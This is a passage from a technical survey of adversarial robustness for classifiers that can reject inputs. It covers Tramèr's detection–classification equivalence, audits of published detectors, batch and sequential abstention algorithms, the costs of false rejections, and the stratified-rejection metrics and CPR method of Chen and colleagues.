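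In the example with classes at 0 and 10, a classifier that splits the line at 5 is robust at distance 4. The converse turns it into a detector that accepts inputs below 1 and inputs of 9 or above, which is nearly the same as the earlier detector.

Building a classifier from a detector preserves clean accuracy, but building a detector from a classifier lowers it to the classifier's *robust* accuracy at ε/2. For example, if class A also had a clean input at 4, the classifier would label it correctly, but the detector would reject it for being too close to the boundary. The detector uses Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary-distance rule with the distance set to half the budget.

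Both constructions require a search that nobody can do exactly on a large neural network. The converse can be approximated in practice by accepting an input only if the classifier can certify that its label stays the same within ε/2. Certification can fail even when the label is stable, so this version rejects more clean inputs than the exact one.

### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 detectors from papers published between 2017 and 2021. If a paper claims that its detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at some distance, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of 75% at half that distance. One can then compare this implied accuracy with that of the best classifiers researchers have built.

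Many of the papers gave only separate rates for missed attacks and false rejections. For these, Tramèr added the two rates to the error on clean inputs and subtracted the sum from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, missed 19% of attacks and rejected 20% of clean images, which gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The sum may count some images twice, so the papers' claims could imply a higher robust accuracy than this calculation gives.

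The table gives eight of the results. The last column is the robust accuracy of the best comparable classifier at half the detector's budget.

| Dataset and year of the detector | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2018 | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
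| CIFAR-10, 2018 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 2017 | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art. Tramèr calls these implied classifiers far superior, and most were, but one was ahead by only 2 percentage points. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb for spotting faulty mathematical proofs, which is to be suspicious of a method that would also prove something much stronger that its inventors never mention.

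The 2021 detector also claimed at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. This was clearly impossible, because that budget is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and informed attackers later broke several of the detectors.

The check can show that a claim is suspicious, but it can't confirm that a detector works. The two detectors that passed did so because the robustness claimed for them was lower. The comparison also needs updating as classifiers improve. With an adversarially trained classifier, the detector of Yun and colleagues withstood attacks on more than 93% of correctly labeled images at 8/255. If that classifier had the leaderboard's average clean accuracy of about 87%, the theorem implies that a classifier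 with around 80% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best comparable classifier in Tramèr's audit already reached 79%, so the theorem gives only weak grounds for doubting this result.

The theorem also sets a target for new detectors. Its converse implies that a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 can be turned into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, if computing time doesn't matter. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far reached at most about 42% at 8/255, but it is fast and labels far more clean images correctly than the slow detector would.

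### Certified detectors

Claims based on tested attacks can be wrong, so Tramèr compared two defenses with proven robustness, a certified CIFAR-10 classifier (Zhang et al., 2020) and a certified detector (Sheikholeslami et al., 2021). If detection is about twice as easy as classification, the detector should do about as well at a given perturbation budget as the classifier does at half that budget.

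| L∞ budget of the detector | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The agreement is close. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector also runs efficiently, so their contribution was to achieve in practice roughly what the slow construction achieves in theory. But this is one pair of methods at two budgets, and the theorem is less informative about certified systems than about others. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the budget, so an impractically slow classifier with record certified accuracy would not be surprising.

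### How far the argument reaches

The theorem shows that a strong detector implies a strong but slow classifier. This doesn't rule out strong detectors, because slow classifiers might be much easier to build than fast ones. However, Tramèr knows of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and cites evidence that the limit is training data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on a simple artificial task, robust classification requires more training data than standard classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its failures on new images aren't due to a lack of computation during training. The theorem's construction adds no training data to the finished detector, and does all its extra computation when an input arrives.

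This argument has become somewhat weaker since 2022, because developers can now use computation to make training data, such as the synthetic images used to set the current CIFAR-10 record. But that computation happens during training, and there is still little reason to think that a search at test time could turn a simple statistical test into a record-breaking classifier. The theorem is therefore still useful as a warning about implausible claims.

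The factor of two gives rejection a real advantage. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the audit had robust accuracies of 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A detector at 20/255 could therefore in principle match a classifier at 10/255, though it would reject many clean images.

Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors with the same factor of two in distance. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy must have a robust error of at least β at distance ε, then every detector with that clean accuracy must have a robust error with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports 2ε.) Results on how much training data robustness requires also carry over, but results that rest on computing time don't. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but a detector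 for such a task would imply only a slow robust classifier, which is consistent with that hardness.

Under robust accuracy with detection, the detector can reject any altered input without penalty. In the example, it rejects an input that has moved from 0 to 1.5, even though that input is obviously closer to A than to B. Measures that penalize such rejections can change the comparison. Under plain robust accuracy, rejection can't help, because replacing ⊥ with any label, even a random one, never lowers the score.

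The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Some attackers place a small patch, such as a sticker, anywhere on an image, and these attacks are usually measured by the size of the patch. This measure breaks the triangle inequality, because a single patch of twice the size can't cover two small patches in opposite corners. The proof therefore fails for patch attacks, and whether a similar theorem holds for them is an open question.

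### When the test inputs arrive as a batch

Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that judge each input separately, against attackers who can reach every point within a fixed distance. Proofs that abstaining helps more rely on changing at least one of these conditions. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any inputs, with no limit on distance, but the system can examine the whole batch before deciding which inputs to reject.

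If all training examples were identical, an ordinary classifier would have no information about the labels of other inputs, so the system must be able to reject. It must also judge inputs as a batch rather than one at a time. An attacker who finds a single accepted error can submit it a thousand times, and the repetition can be detected only by examining the copies together.

A small example shows how the batch helps. The system has to learn which interval on a line is positive, but every training example is negative. The positive interval must lie in a gap between neighboring training examples, but the system can't tell which one. It rejects the test inputs in every gap that contains more than k of them and labels all other test inputs negative. Since the positive interval lies in only one gap, the system makes at most k errors.

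The general algorithm, Rejectron, chooses among a fixed class C of possible rules, for example all straight-line boundaries:

1. Find a rule h in C that fits the labeled training examples.
2. Look for another rule c in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected. (Here ε is a permitted error rate, not a distance.)
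3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm can't stop while h mislabels more than a fraction ε of the batch, because the true rule would then qualify as c. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on every error. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it should reject few new inputs of the same kind. Each repetition rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there can be at most 1/ε repetitions.

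Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound with n training examples and n test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels in the batch and the share of clean inputs that the system would reject are each at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The number d is the VC dimension of C, a measure of how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 17% with 10,000 examples and about 2% with a million. The bound is useless when d is larger than n, as it probably is for modern image networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a lower bound that shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), so no algorithm can do much better for every class of rules.

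The guarantee depends on the inputs arriving as a batch, and on the attacker submitting all of them before the system decides what to reject. The attacker may know h and everything else about the system. This setup suits a platform that scans the day's uploads every night better than a car that has to read a sign at once. The guarantee limits only the share of errors. With a million test inputs, a 2% limit allows 20,000 wrong labels, and all of them could be on inputs that the attacker cares about.

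Another assumption is that some rule in C is always right. If the best rule errs on a share η of the inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is on the order of 10% for η = 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some people, as in systems that guess gender from faces, because rejecting some people's inputs more often than others' can also do harm.

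They tested a variant on handwritten letters, and it reached high accuracy in two setups. In one it rejected mostly repeated errors, and in the other mostly capital letters, which were missing from the training data. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, note that the approach performed poorly with larger networks in a practical deep learning setting against GMSA, an attack aimed at systems that use the test batch. They combined batch access and rejection differently and report significantly better robust accuracy against both GMSA and AutoAttack.

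### When the attacker can't choose the direction

A small change to an image can greatly change its representation in the network. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, model an attacker who can move the representation any distance, but only along a random line through its starting point.

A classifier that cannot abstain always has at least one vulnerable class. It must label every point in the space of representations, including those in a ball so large that nearly all real data lie close to its center. Some class occupies at most half of this ball, so a random point in the ball has a different label from an example of that class with a probability of about one half. If it does, an attacker who can move the example's representation along the line through that point can change its label. The argument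 works for any shape of decision boundary.

With abstention, a simple rule can defeat this attacker. The system finds the nearest training example and returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause a wrong label, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. In a space with many dimensions, a random line almost never does. With m training examples, n dimensions and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the probability of a successful attack is at most about

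$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}$$

where c is a constant. If cτ/r were 1/2, then 512 dimensions would make this negligible even with millions of training examples.

Real representations don't separate the classes that well. Balcan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to place images of the same class close together in 512 dimensions, and computed exactly the best attack along a random line. For the last two rows, they first deleted every training example within τ of an example from another class.

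| Classifier | Wrong labels on clean images | Wrong labels under attack | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no abstention | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest example, τ = 3.0 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearest example, τ = 2.0 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2.0, after deletion | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| τ = 3.0, after deletion | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The threshold alone still let through at least a third of the attacks. After the deletion, errors under attack fell below 5%, and few clean images were rejected.

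This is possible because Balcan and colleagues assume that the attack moves the representation in a random direction. They accept that an attacker who can move it any distance in any direction always wins. They suggest that the assumption fits changes in brightness, contrast or rotation. It doesn't fit the gradient attacks in most of the literature, which steer a representation toward another class.

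Abstention has its large advantage here partly because the defender doesn't know the direction of the attacker's line, so a fixed classifier must handle every possible line at once. If the defender knew the line, a slow classifier could search along it for an accepted point, much as in Tramèr's construction, and recover the right label.

### When inputs arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a system that keeps learning while it is in use. In each of T rounds, the system receives either a clean input drawn from a fixed distribution or an arbitrary input injected by an adversary. It returns a label or abstains, and then learns the true label, but it never learns which inputs were injected. Its total error is the number of wrong labels plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs, so abstaining on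 an injected input adds no error.

Suppose a system must learn a threshold between 0 and 1, with negative inputs below it and positive ones above. After some rounds, the largest known negative is 0.4 and the smallest known positive is 0.6. If the system must always give a label, the adversary can keep injecting inputs from the gap between them and force errors in a constant share of all rounds. A system that abstains inside the gap never mislabels an input. It also rarely abstains on clean inputs, because a new clean input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier clean inputs on its side. After n clean inputs, this happens with probability at most 2/(n + 1). The expected number of wrong abstentions over T rounds therefore grows only like 2 log T, which is about 28 in a million rounds.

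The injected inputs do no harm in this example because their labels are correct. Each one can only narrow the gap.

Abstaining at the slightest doubt doesn't work for all kinds of rules. If the positives form an interval, a tiny interval could lie almost anywhere, so the system would abstain nearly all the time. Goel and colleagues therefore let the system risk a mistake, but only if the mistake would greatly narrow the possible rules. Their algorithm tracks how much flexibility remains among the rules that fit all labels so far. For each new input, it computes how much would remain after each of the two possible labels. If both labels would leave at least 60% of the current flexibility, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake cuts the flexibility to 60% or less of its current level.

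For rules with VC dimension d, the algorithm gives on the order of d² log T wrong labels over T rounds and at most 6d wrong abstentions on average, however many inputs the adversary injects. With d = 5 and a million rounds, that is a few hundred wrong labels and at most 30 wrong abstentions. The algorithm has to know the exact distribution of clean inputs to measure flexibility.

Two more assumptions are essential. Abstaining on injected inputs must carry no penalty, or the adversary could increase the error just by injecting more of them. Injected inputs must also have correct labels under the rule the system is trying to learn. If the distribution is known, the algorithm needs the true label only in rounds where it makes a prediction, but many deployed classifiers never receive even that much feedback.

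### What it costs not to know the clean distribution

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that when the system doesn't know the distribution of clean inputs in advance, its total error over T rounds can be on the order of √T, even for some classes with VC dimension 1. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14.

The proof hides the clean inputs among similar injected ones. It divides the T rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects all the others. Only about one in √T inputs is positive. If the system abstains, the probability that this is a mistake is about 1/√T, because the input is rarely clean. If it predicts "negative", the probability of a mistake is also about 1/√T. Whatever it does, the error over T rounds adds up to the order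 of √T. A system that knew the clean distribution would recognize the clean block and could abstain on all the others without penalty.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this to a trade-off between the two kinds of error. For certain classes with VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the system to make either at least T^α/32 wrong labels or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions on average. This result does not apply to the threshold example, because the cautious system there needs no knowledge of the distribution.

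For VC dimension 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes close to this limit. For other classes, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm AbstainBoost combines many weak predictors. It guarantees at most on the order of T^(3α) wrong labels and d²T^(1−α) wrong abstentions, for α up to 1/3. The table shows the growth rates for a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or the factor d².

| α | Wrong abstentions | Wrong labels, VC dimension 1 | Wrong labels, AbstainBoost |
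|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 32 | 31,600 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

For VC dimension 1, cutting wrong abstentions to a tenth raises the number of wrong labels tenfold. With AbstainBoost, the same reduction raises wrong labels by much more, and at α = 1/3 its guarantee puts no useful limit on them. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could eliminate this difference.

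The general guarantee for AbstainBoost also assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the injected inputs in advance, unlike the informed attackers who broke most published detectors. Against adversaries who adapt during the rounds, Yu and Blanchard's guarantee covers only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. With p features, the bound on wrong abstentions includes a factor of about p^4.67. For ten features and α = 1/4, this bound falls below the total number of rounds only after more than 10¹⁸ rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

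Edelman and Goel do better for linear classifiers with two features, with a total error on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds, or about 10,000 in a million. It is an open question whether any algorithm can keep both kinds of error low against adaptive adversaries for every class with a finite VC dimension.

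## What does rejection cost when an input is clean or only slightly changed?

When attacks are rare, nearly all the inputs that a classifier rejects are clean. If an attacker has altered one input in 10,000 and the classifier rejects 5% of clean inputs, it rejects about 500 clean inputs for each attack. Robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection don't reflect this, because both assume that the attacker can alter every input.

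### Base rates

Let π be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, d the share of those that the classifier rejects, and φ the false rejection rate. The probability that a rejected input is an attack is

$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\varphi}$$

The table gives the result for one attack in 10,000 inputs and a classifier that rejects every attack.

| False rejection rate | Honest inputs refused per attack | Share of rejections that are attacks |
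|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that developers still didn't understand how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Most machine learning detectors had rates of around one in a hundred, and very few had rates as low as one in a thousand.

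Research on adversarial examples often allows a detector to reject 5% of clean inputs. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposed an early detector, notes that most real inputs are benign and that a high false positive rate would make a detector useless for many security tasks. It sets the detector's threshold to reject at most 5% of legitimate inputs.

When one input in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier rejects 5% of clean inputs, rejection is worthwhile only if stopping one attack prevents more harm than 500 false rejections cause. If the classifier catches only half of the attacks, there are 1,000 false rejections for each attack stopped. That might be acceptable for a bank checking large transfers, but probably not for a photo app.

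This calculation treats every false rejection as a loss, although the classifier would have mislabeled some of those inputs. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, an adversarially trained network labeled 84.84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a confidence threshold rejected 13% of all clean images. Their figures imply that the network would have labeled slightly less than half of the rejected images correctly.

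The harm from a false rejection depends on how the rejected input is handled. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, 500 rejections take almost 17 hours. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) explains that false positives are particularly expensive for security companies because they disrupt clients' normal operations and usually need prompt investigation. If nobody is available to check, the user loses the service.

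### Attackers who want a refusal

Some attackers can achieve their goal by making a system reject legitimate inputs, without causing a wrong label. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) considers such attackers in a system for industrial maintenance. A network predicts from sensor data how many operating cycles a machine has left, and a language model uses the prediction to decide whether to order repairs. A machine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. ConfGuard therefore compares each prediction with recent ones for the same machine. If the prediction breaks this pattern by more than a threshold, ConfGuard abstains and passes the decision to a human planner.

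On clean data from simulated aircraft engines, ConfGuard abstained on 2.7% of the sensor readings. An attacker who can't cause a wrong maintenance decision may still alter the readings to make ConfGuard abstain much more often. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a second goal for attackers, because it stops the language model from doing useful work and passes its decisions to human planners. The planners would probably notice the extra cases, whereas a wrong decision might go unnoticed until the engine fails.

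ConfGuard's false rejection rate can also exceed its target. It compares new predictions only with ones it has accepted, so after a false rejection its record is out of date, and it may reject the next readings too. When Arunkumar and colleagues set the threshold from individual readings and aimed for 5%, one version abstained on 14% of clean test readings. They then calibrated the threshold on complete machine histories, which keeps the expected rate at or below the target if the new machines resemble those in the calibration set. A 5% target requires at least 19 clean histories. The limit applies to the average over machines, so ConfGuard could still abstain far more often on a particular one.

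*RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who wants people to stop trusting the detector. The attacker alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels the text correctly. For example, a moderator receives a warning about a hateful post, checks it, and finds that the classifier labeled it correctly as hate speech. After enough of these false alarms, the company may pay for a new detector or stop using detectors.

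*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) has a more optimistic result, in a simple model where a person can change one observed feature to get a better decision. If the decision-maker chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves them worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining. This guarantee is weak, because the decision-maker can always choose never to abstain, and it doesn't cover a developer who has misjudged how people will respond.

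### Why more robustness means more refusals

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proved that enlarging the region where a classifier abstains makes the classifier more robust but worsens its performance on clean inputs, wherever in the input space that region lies.

Their setting has two classes, 0 and 1, which make up shares p₀ and p₁ of all inputs. Clean inputs from the two classes have probability densities f₀ and f₁, and attacked inputs have densities f̃₀ and f̃₁. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and mislabels.

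Now enlarge the abstention region without moving the boundary between the two labels. Let A₀ be the part of the added region where the classifier used to answer 0, and A₁ the part where it used to answer 1. The nominal error rises by

$$p_0\int_{A_0} f_0\,dx+p_1\int_{A_1} f_1\,dx$$

These are the clean inputs that the classifier used to label correctly. It also abstains on some that it used to mislabel, but those counted as errors already. The adversarial error falls by

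$$p_0\int_{A_1}\tilde f_0\,dx+p_1\int_{A_0}\tilde f_1\,dx$$

These are the attacked inputs that used to get a wrong label. (The printed proof swaps A₀ and A₁ in this expression, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Both changes are positive as long as some inputs of each kind fall in the added region.

Al Makdah and colleagues give an example with a single feature x. Class 0 has the density 1.5e^(−1.5x), and class 1 has 0.5e^(−0.5x). The attack changes the rate from 1.5 to 1.2 for class 0 and from 0.5 to 0.7 for class 1, which makes the classes more alike. The values in the table are calculated from these densities, assuming that the classes are equally common and that the boundary is at about x = 1.1, where the error without abstention is lowest.

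| | Never abstain | Abstain within 0.5 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs mislabeled | 30.8% | 17.5% |
| Clean inputs abstained on | 0% | 30.4% |
| Nominal error | 30.8% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial error | 40.2% | 24.5% |

Abstaining cuts adversarial error by about 16 percentage points but raises nominal error by about 17. It also cuts the share of clean inputs that are mislabeled by 13 points. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their method does worse on clean inputs because it abstains more often, not because it misclassifies more of them.

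The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are only two classes, and their densities are known.
- The boundary between the labels stays where it is. Moving it at the same time might reduce both errors.
- The new abstention region contains the old one. The theorem doesn't compare regions that only partly overlap, and some are better than others. In the example, abstaining only above the boundary, with the same nominal error of 47.9%, leaves an adversarial error of 28.4% instead of 24.5%.
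- Abstaining on an attacked input costs nothing, while abstaining on a clean input counts as a full error.
- The distribution of attacked inputs stays the same when the region grows.

Whether there is a trade-off depends on the penalty for abstaining on clean inputs. Under Chow's rule, this penalty is a fraction c of the penalty for an error. In the example, if c is below about 0.44, abstaining near the boundary reduces both the total loss on clean inputs and the adversarial error.

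Enlarging the rejection region can't help an informed attacker, because the classifier then accepts fewer wrong answers. But the attacker would adapt to the new region. If the attacker can find other accepted errors within the perturbation budget, the classifier will reject more clean inputs without becoming more robust.

The theorem covers only two classes, but Al Makdah and colleagues also tested four classifiers on the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, rejecting inputs that fell below a confidence threshold. As they raised the threshold, nominal error rose and adversarial error fell for all four.

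Laidlaw and Feizi had earlier proposed choosing a point on this trade-off by minimizing clean error plus λ times adversarial error. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, setting λ = 1 treats an accepted attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a failure on a clean input.

### Penalizing the rejection of small changes

CCAT trains a network to be less confident on attacked images. Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.30% of MNIST test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, too little to stop an ordinary network from recognizing a handwritten digit. CCAT still looks good by the usual measures, as it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at an L∞ budget of 0.4.

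Training leads to such rejections because, with a training budget of 0.3, the target probability for the true label has already fallen to about 55% at a change of 0.02. The 99.30% figure is for changes chosen by an attacker, so random noise of the same size might cause far fewer rejections.

Robust accuracy with detection misses this problem because rejecting an altered input is free, while plain robust accuracy counts every rejection as an error. Chen and colleagues propose a setting between the two, called stratified rejection, in which rejecting a small change costs at least as much as rejecting a large one. Their rejection loss ℓ(r) gives the cost, between 0 and 1, of rejecting an input that an attacker has moved by a distance r. They consider two shapes:

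$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbf 1\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\},\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac r\varepsilon\Big)^t$$

The step loss counts a rejection as a full error if the input has changed by up to a fraction α₀ of the budget ε, and gives no penalty for rejecting larger changes. The ramp loss for a rejection falls gradually from 1 for a clean input to 0 for a change that uses the full budget. A larger exponent t makes it fall faster, so that only rejections of very small changes are penalized heavily.

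The total robust loss lets the attacker choose whichever outcome costs the classifier most:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\max\big(\mathbf 1\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\;\mathbf 1\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

If any change within the attacker's budget gets a wrong label accepted, the loss is 1. Otherwise the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a rejection, because rejecting a smaller change gives a higher loss.

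A developer may not know the right rejection loss in advance, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the robust error curve s(α), for α between 0 and 1. It gives the share of inputs for which an attacker can force a rejection with a change of at most αε or get a wrong label accepted with a change of at most ε. At α = 0 it equals the robust error with detection, and at α = 1 it equals the ordinary robust error. The curve never falls as α grows, and it is flat for a classifier that never rejects.

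The total robust loss follows from the curve. For the step loss it is s(α₀), and for the ramp loss it is

$$L=t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

### An example with two classifiers

Suppose classifier A never rejects an input and has s = 0.5 for every α. Classifier B can reject inputs, and has s = 0.3 for α below 0.5 and s = 0.7 for α above 0.5.

Out of 1,000 images, A loses 500 to wrong labels. B loses 300 regardless of the rejection loss, and keeps the correct label on another 300 whatever the attacker does. On the remaining 400, the attacker can't get B to accept a wrong label but can force a rejection with a change half as large as the budget allows. Whether A or B does better depends on the loss assigned to those 400 rejections.

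| Rejection loss | Cost of each of the 400 rejections | Total robust loss of A | Total robust loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ramp (t = 1) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic ramp (t = 2) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Step at α₀ = 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Under the linear ramp, the 400 rejections count as much as 200 errors, so A and B tie. Under the quadratic ramp, they count as much as 100 errors, so B wins. The step loss counts each rejection as a full error because half the budget is below the cutoff of 0.6, so A wins. With a cutoff of 0.4, B would win with a loss of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for A.

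The distance r is useful for evaluation, but a deployed system can't measure it because it doesn't have the original input. Chen and colleagues also note that the harm from a rejection may depend on the input. For example, it is more serious for a car to reject a stop sign than a parking sign.

### When rejection lowers the total loss

Chen and colleagues proved when a reject option can help, for two classes. Take any classifier f* that never rejects, and let a new classifier reject every input within a distance δε of f*'s decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. The new classifier's robust error curve then satisfies

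$$s(\alpha)\le R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\;(1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

where the right-hand side is the robust error of f* at distance ε′.

Each term in the maximum corresponds to one way the classifier can fail. If a change of size αε leads to a rejection, the altered input lies within δε of the boundary, so the original lies within (α + δ)ε of it. If the new classifier accepts an altered input and mislabels it, that input lies more than δε beyond the boundary. The attacker can move an input by at most ε, so the original lies within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary.

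When α is less than 1 − δ, ε′ is smaller than ε, so the new classifier does at least as well as f* at that point on the curve. For larger α, it may do worse. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that on some simple data no classifier can beat it. With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, the bound gives the factor of two between detecting and classifying that Tramèr proved.

Suppose the budget is 8 steps, f* makes no errors on clean inputs, and all inputs lie more than 6 steps from the boundary. With δ = 1/4, the new classifier rejects anything within 2 steps of the boundary. A change of up to 4 steps never causes a rejection. A change of 8 steps can push an input less than 2 steps past the boundary, where the new classifier rejects it, so no attack gets a wrong label accepted. An attack can make f* mislabel any input that lies between 6 and 8 steps from the boundary.

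Rejection also creates losses on inputs between 8 and 10 steps away. These were safe with f*, but an attacker can now push them close enough to the boundary to force a rejection. Suppose 20% of inputs lie 7.2 steps away, 30% lie 8.8 steps away, and the rest lie much further. The total robust loss of f* is 0.20. The new classifier rejects the nearer group after a change of 5.2 steps and the other after 6.8, which gives losses of 0.35 and 0.15 per input under the linear ramp. Its total loss is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.115, so rejection helps. Under a step loss at α₀ = 0.9, the rejections in both groups count as full errors, and its total loss is 0.50.

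Rejection therefore helps when many inputs lie just inside the attacker's reach and rejecting large changes carries a small penalty. It does harm when many inputs lie just outside that reach and those rejections carry a large penalty.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) is a practical version of this construction. Chen and colleagues apply it to an adversarially trained network without retraining it:

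1. Run the network on the input x and record its label.
2. Starting from x, take m steps of projected gradient descent, each of which makes that label less likely. Keep the total change within a small L∞ distance called the consistency radius.
3. Run the network on the result. If the label has changed, reject x. Otherwise return the recorded label.

On CIFAR-10, m is 10 and the consistency radius is 0.0055, about 1.4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that CPR rejects about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The idea resembles Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary-distance rule.

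CPR's main drawback is the computation it requires. Ten gradient steps need ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, in addition to the two forward passes that produce the labels.

To measure the whole curve, Chen and colleagues attacked CPR in two ways. An inner attack searches for a small change that causes a rejection, for example by lowering the network's confidence. An outer attack tries each wrong label in turn, searching for an image that gets that label both before and after CPR's gradient steps. CPR's steps have no usable gradient, so the attack runs them in full but ignores them when calculating how to change the image. Each attack ran for 200 steps from several starting points. An image counted as a failure if any attack succeeded.

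The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a small network. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and rectified confidence is the method of Pang and colleagues. Training used perturbations of up to 8/255, so the attack at 16/255 is larger than any the networks were trained on. The total robust loss in the last column uses the linear ramp.

| Method | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 | Total robust loss, 8/255 |
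|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% | 0.524 |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% | 0.515 |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% | 0.524 |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0.992 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 0.464 |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 57.1% | 21.9% | 0.457 |

CPR did best on all three robustness measures, and it rejected fewer clean images than the confidence threshold did on the same adversarially trained network. CCAT's total loss is close to the maximum of 1 because an attacker can make it reject almost any image by changing the image slightly. Its robust accuracy with detection is also lower than the 43.7% measured under the original attack of Stutz and colleagues.

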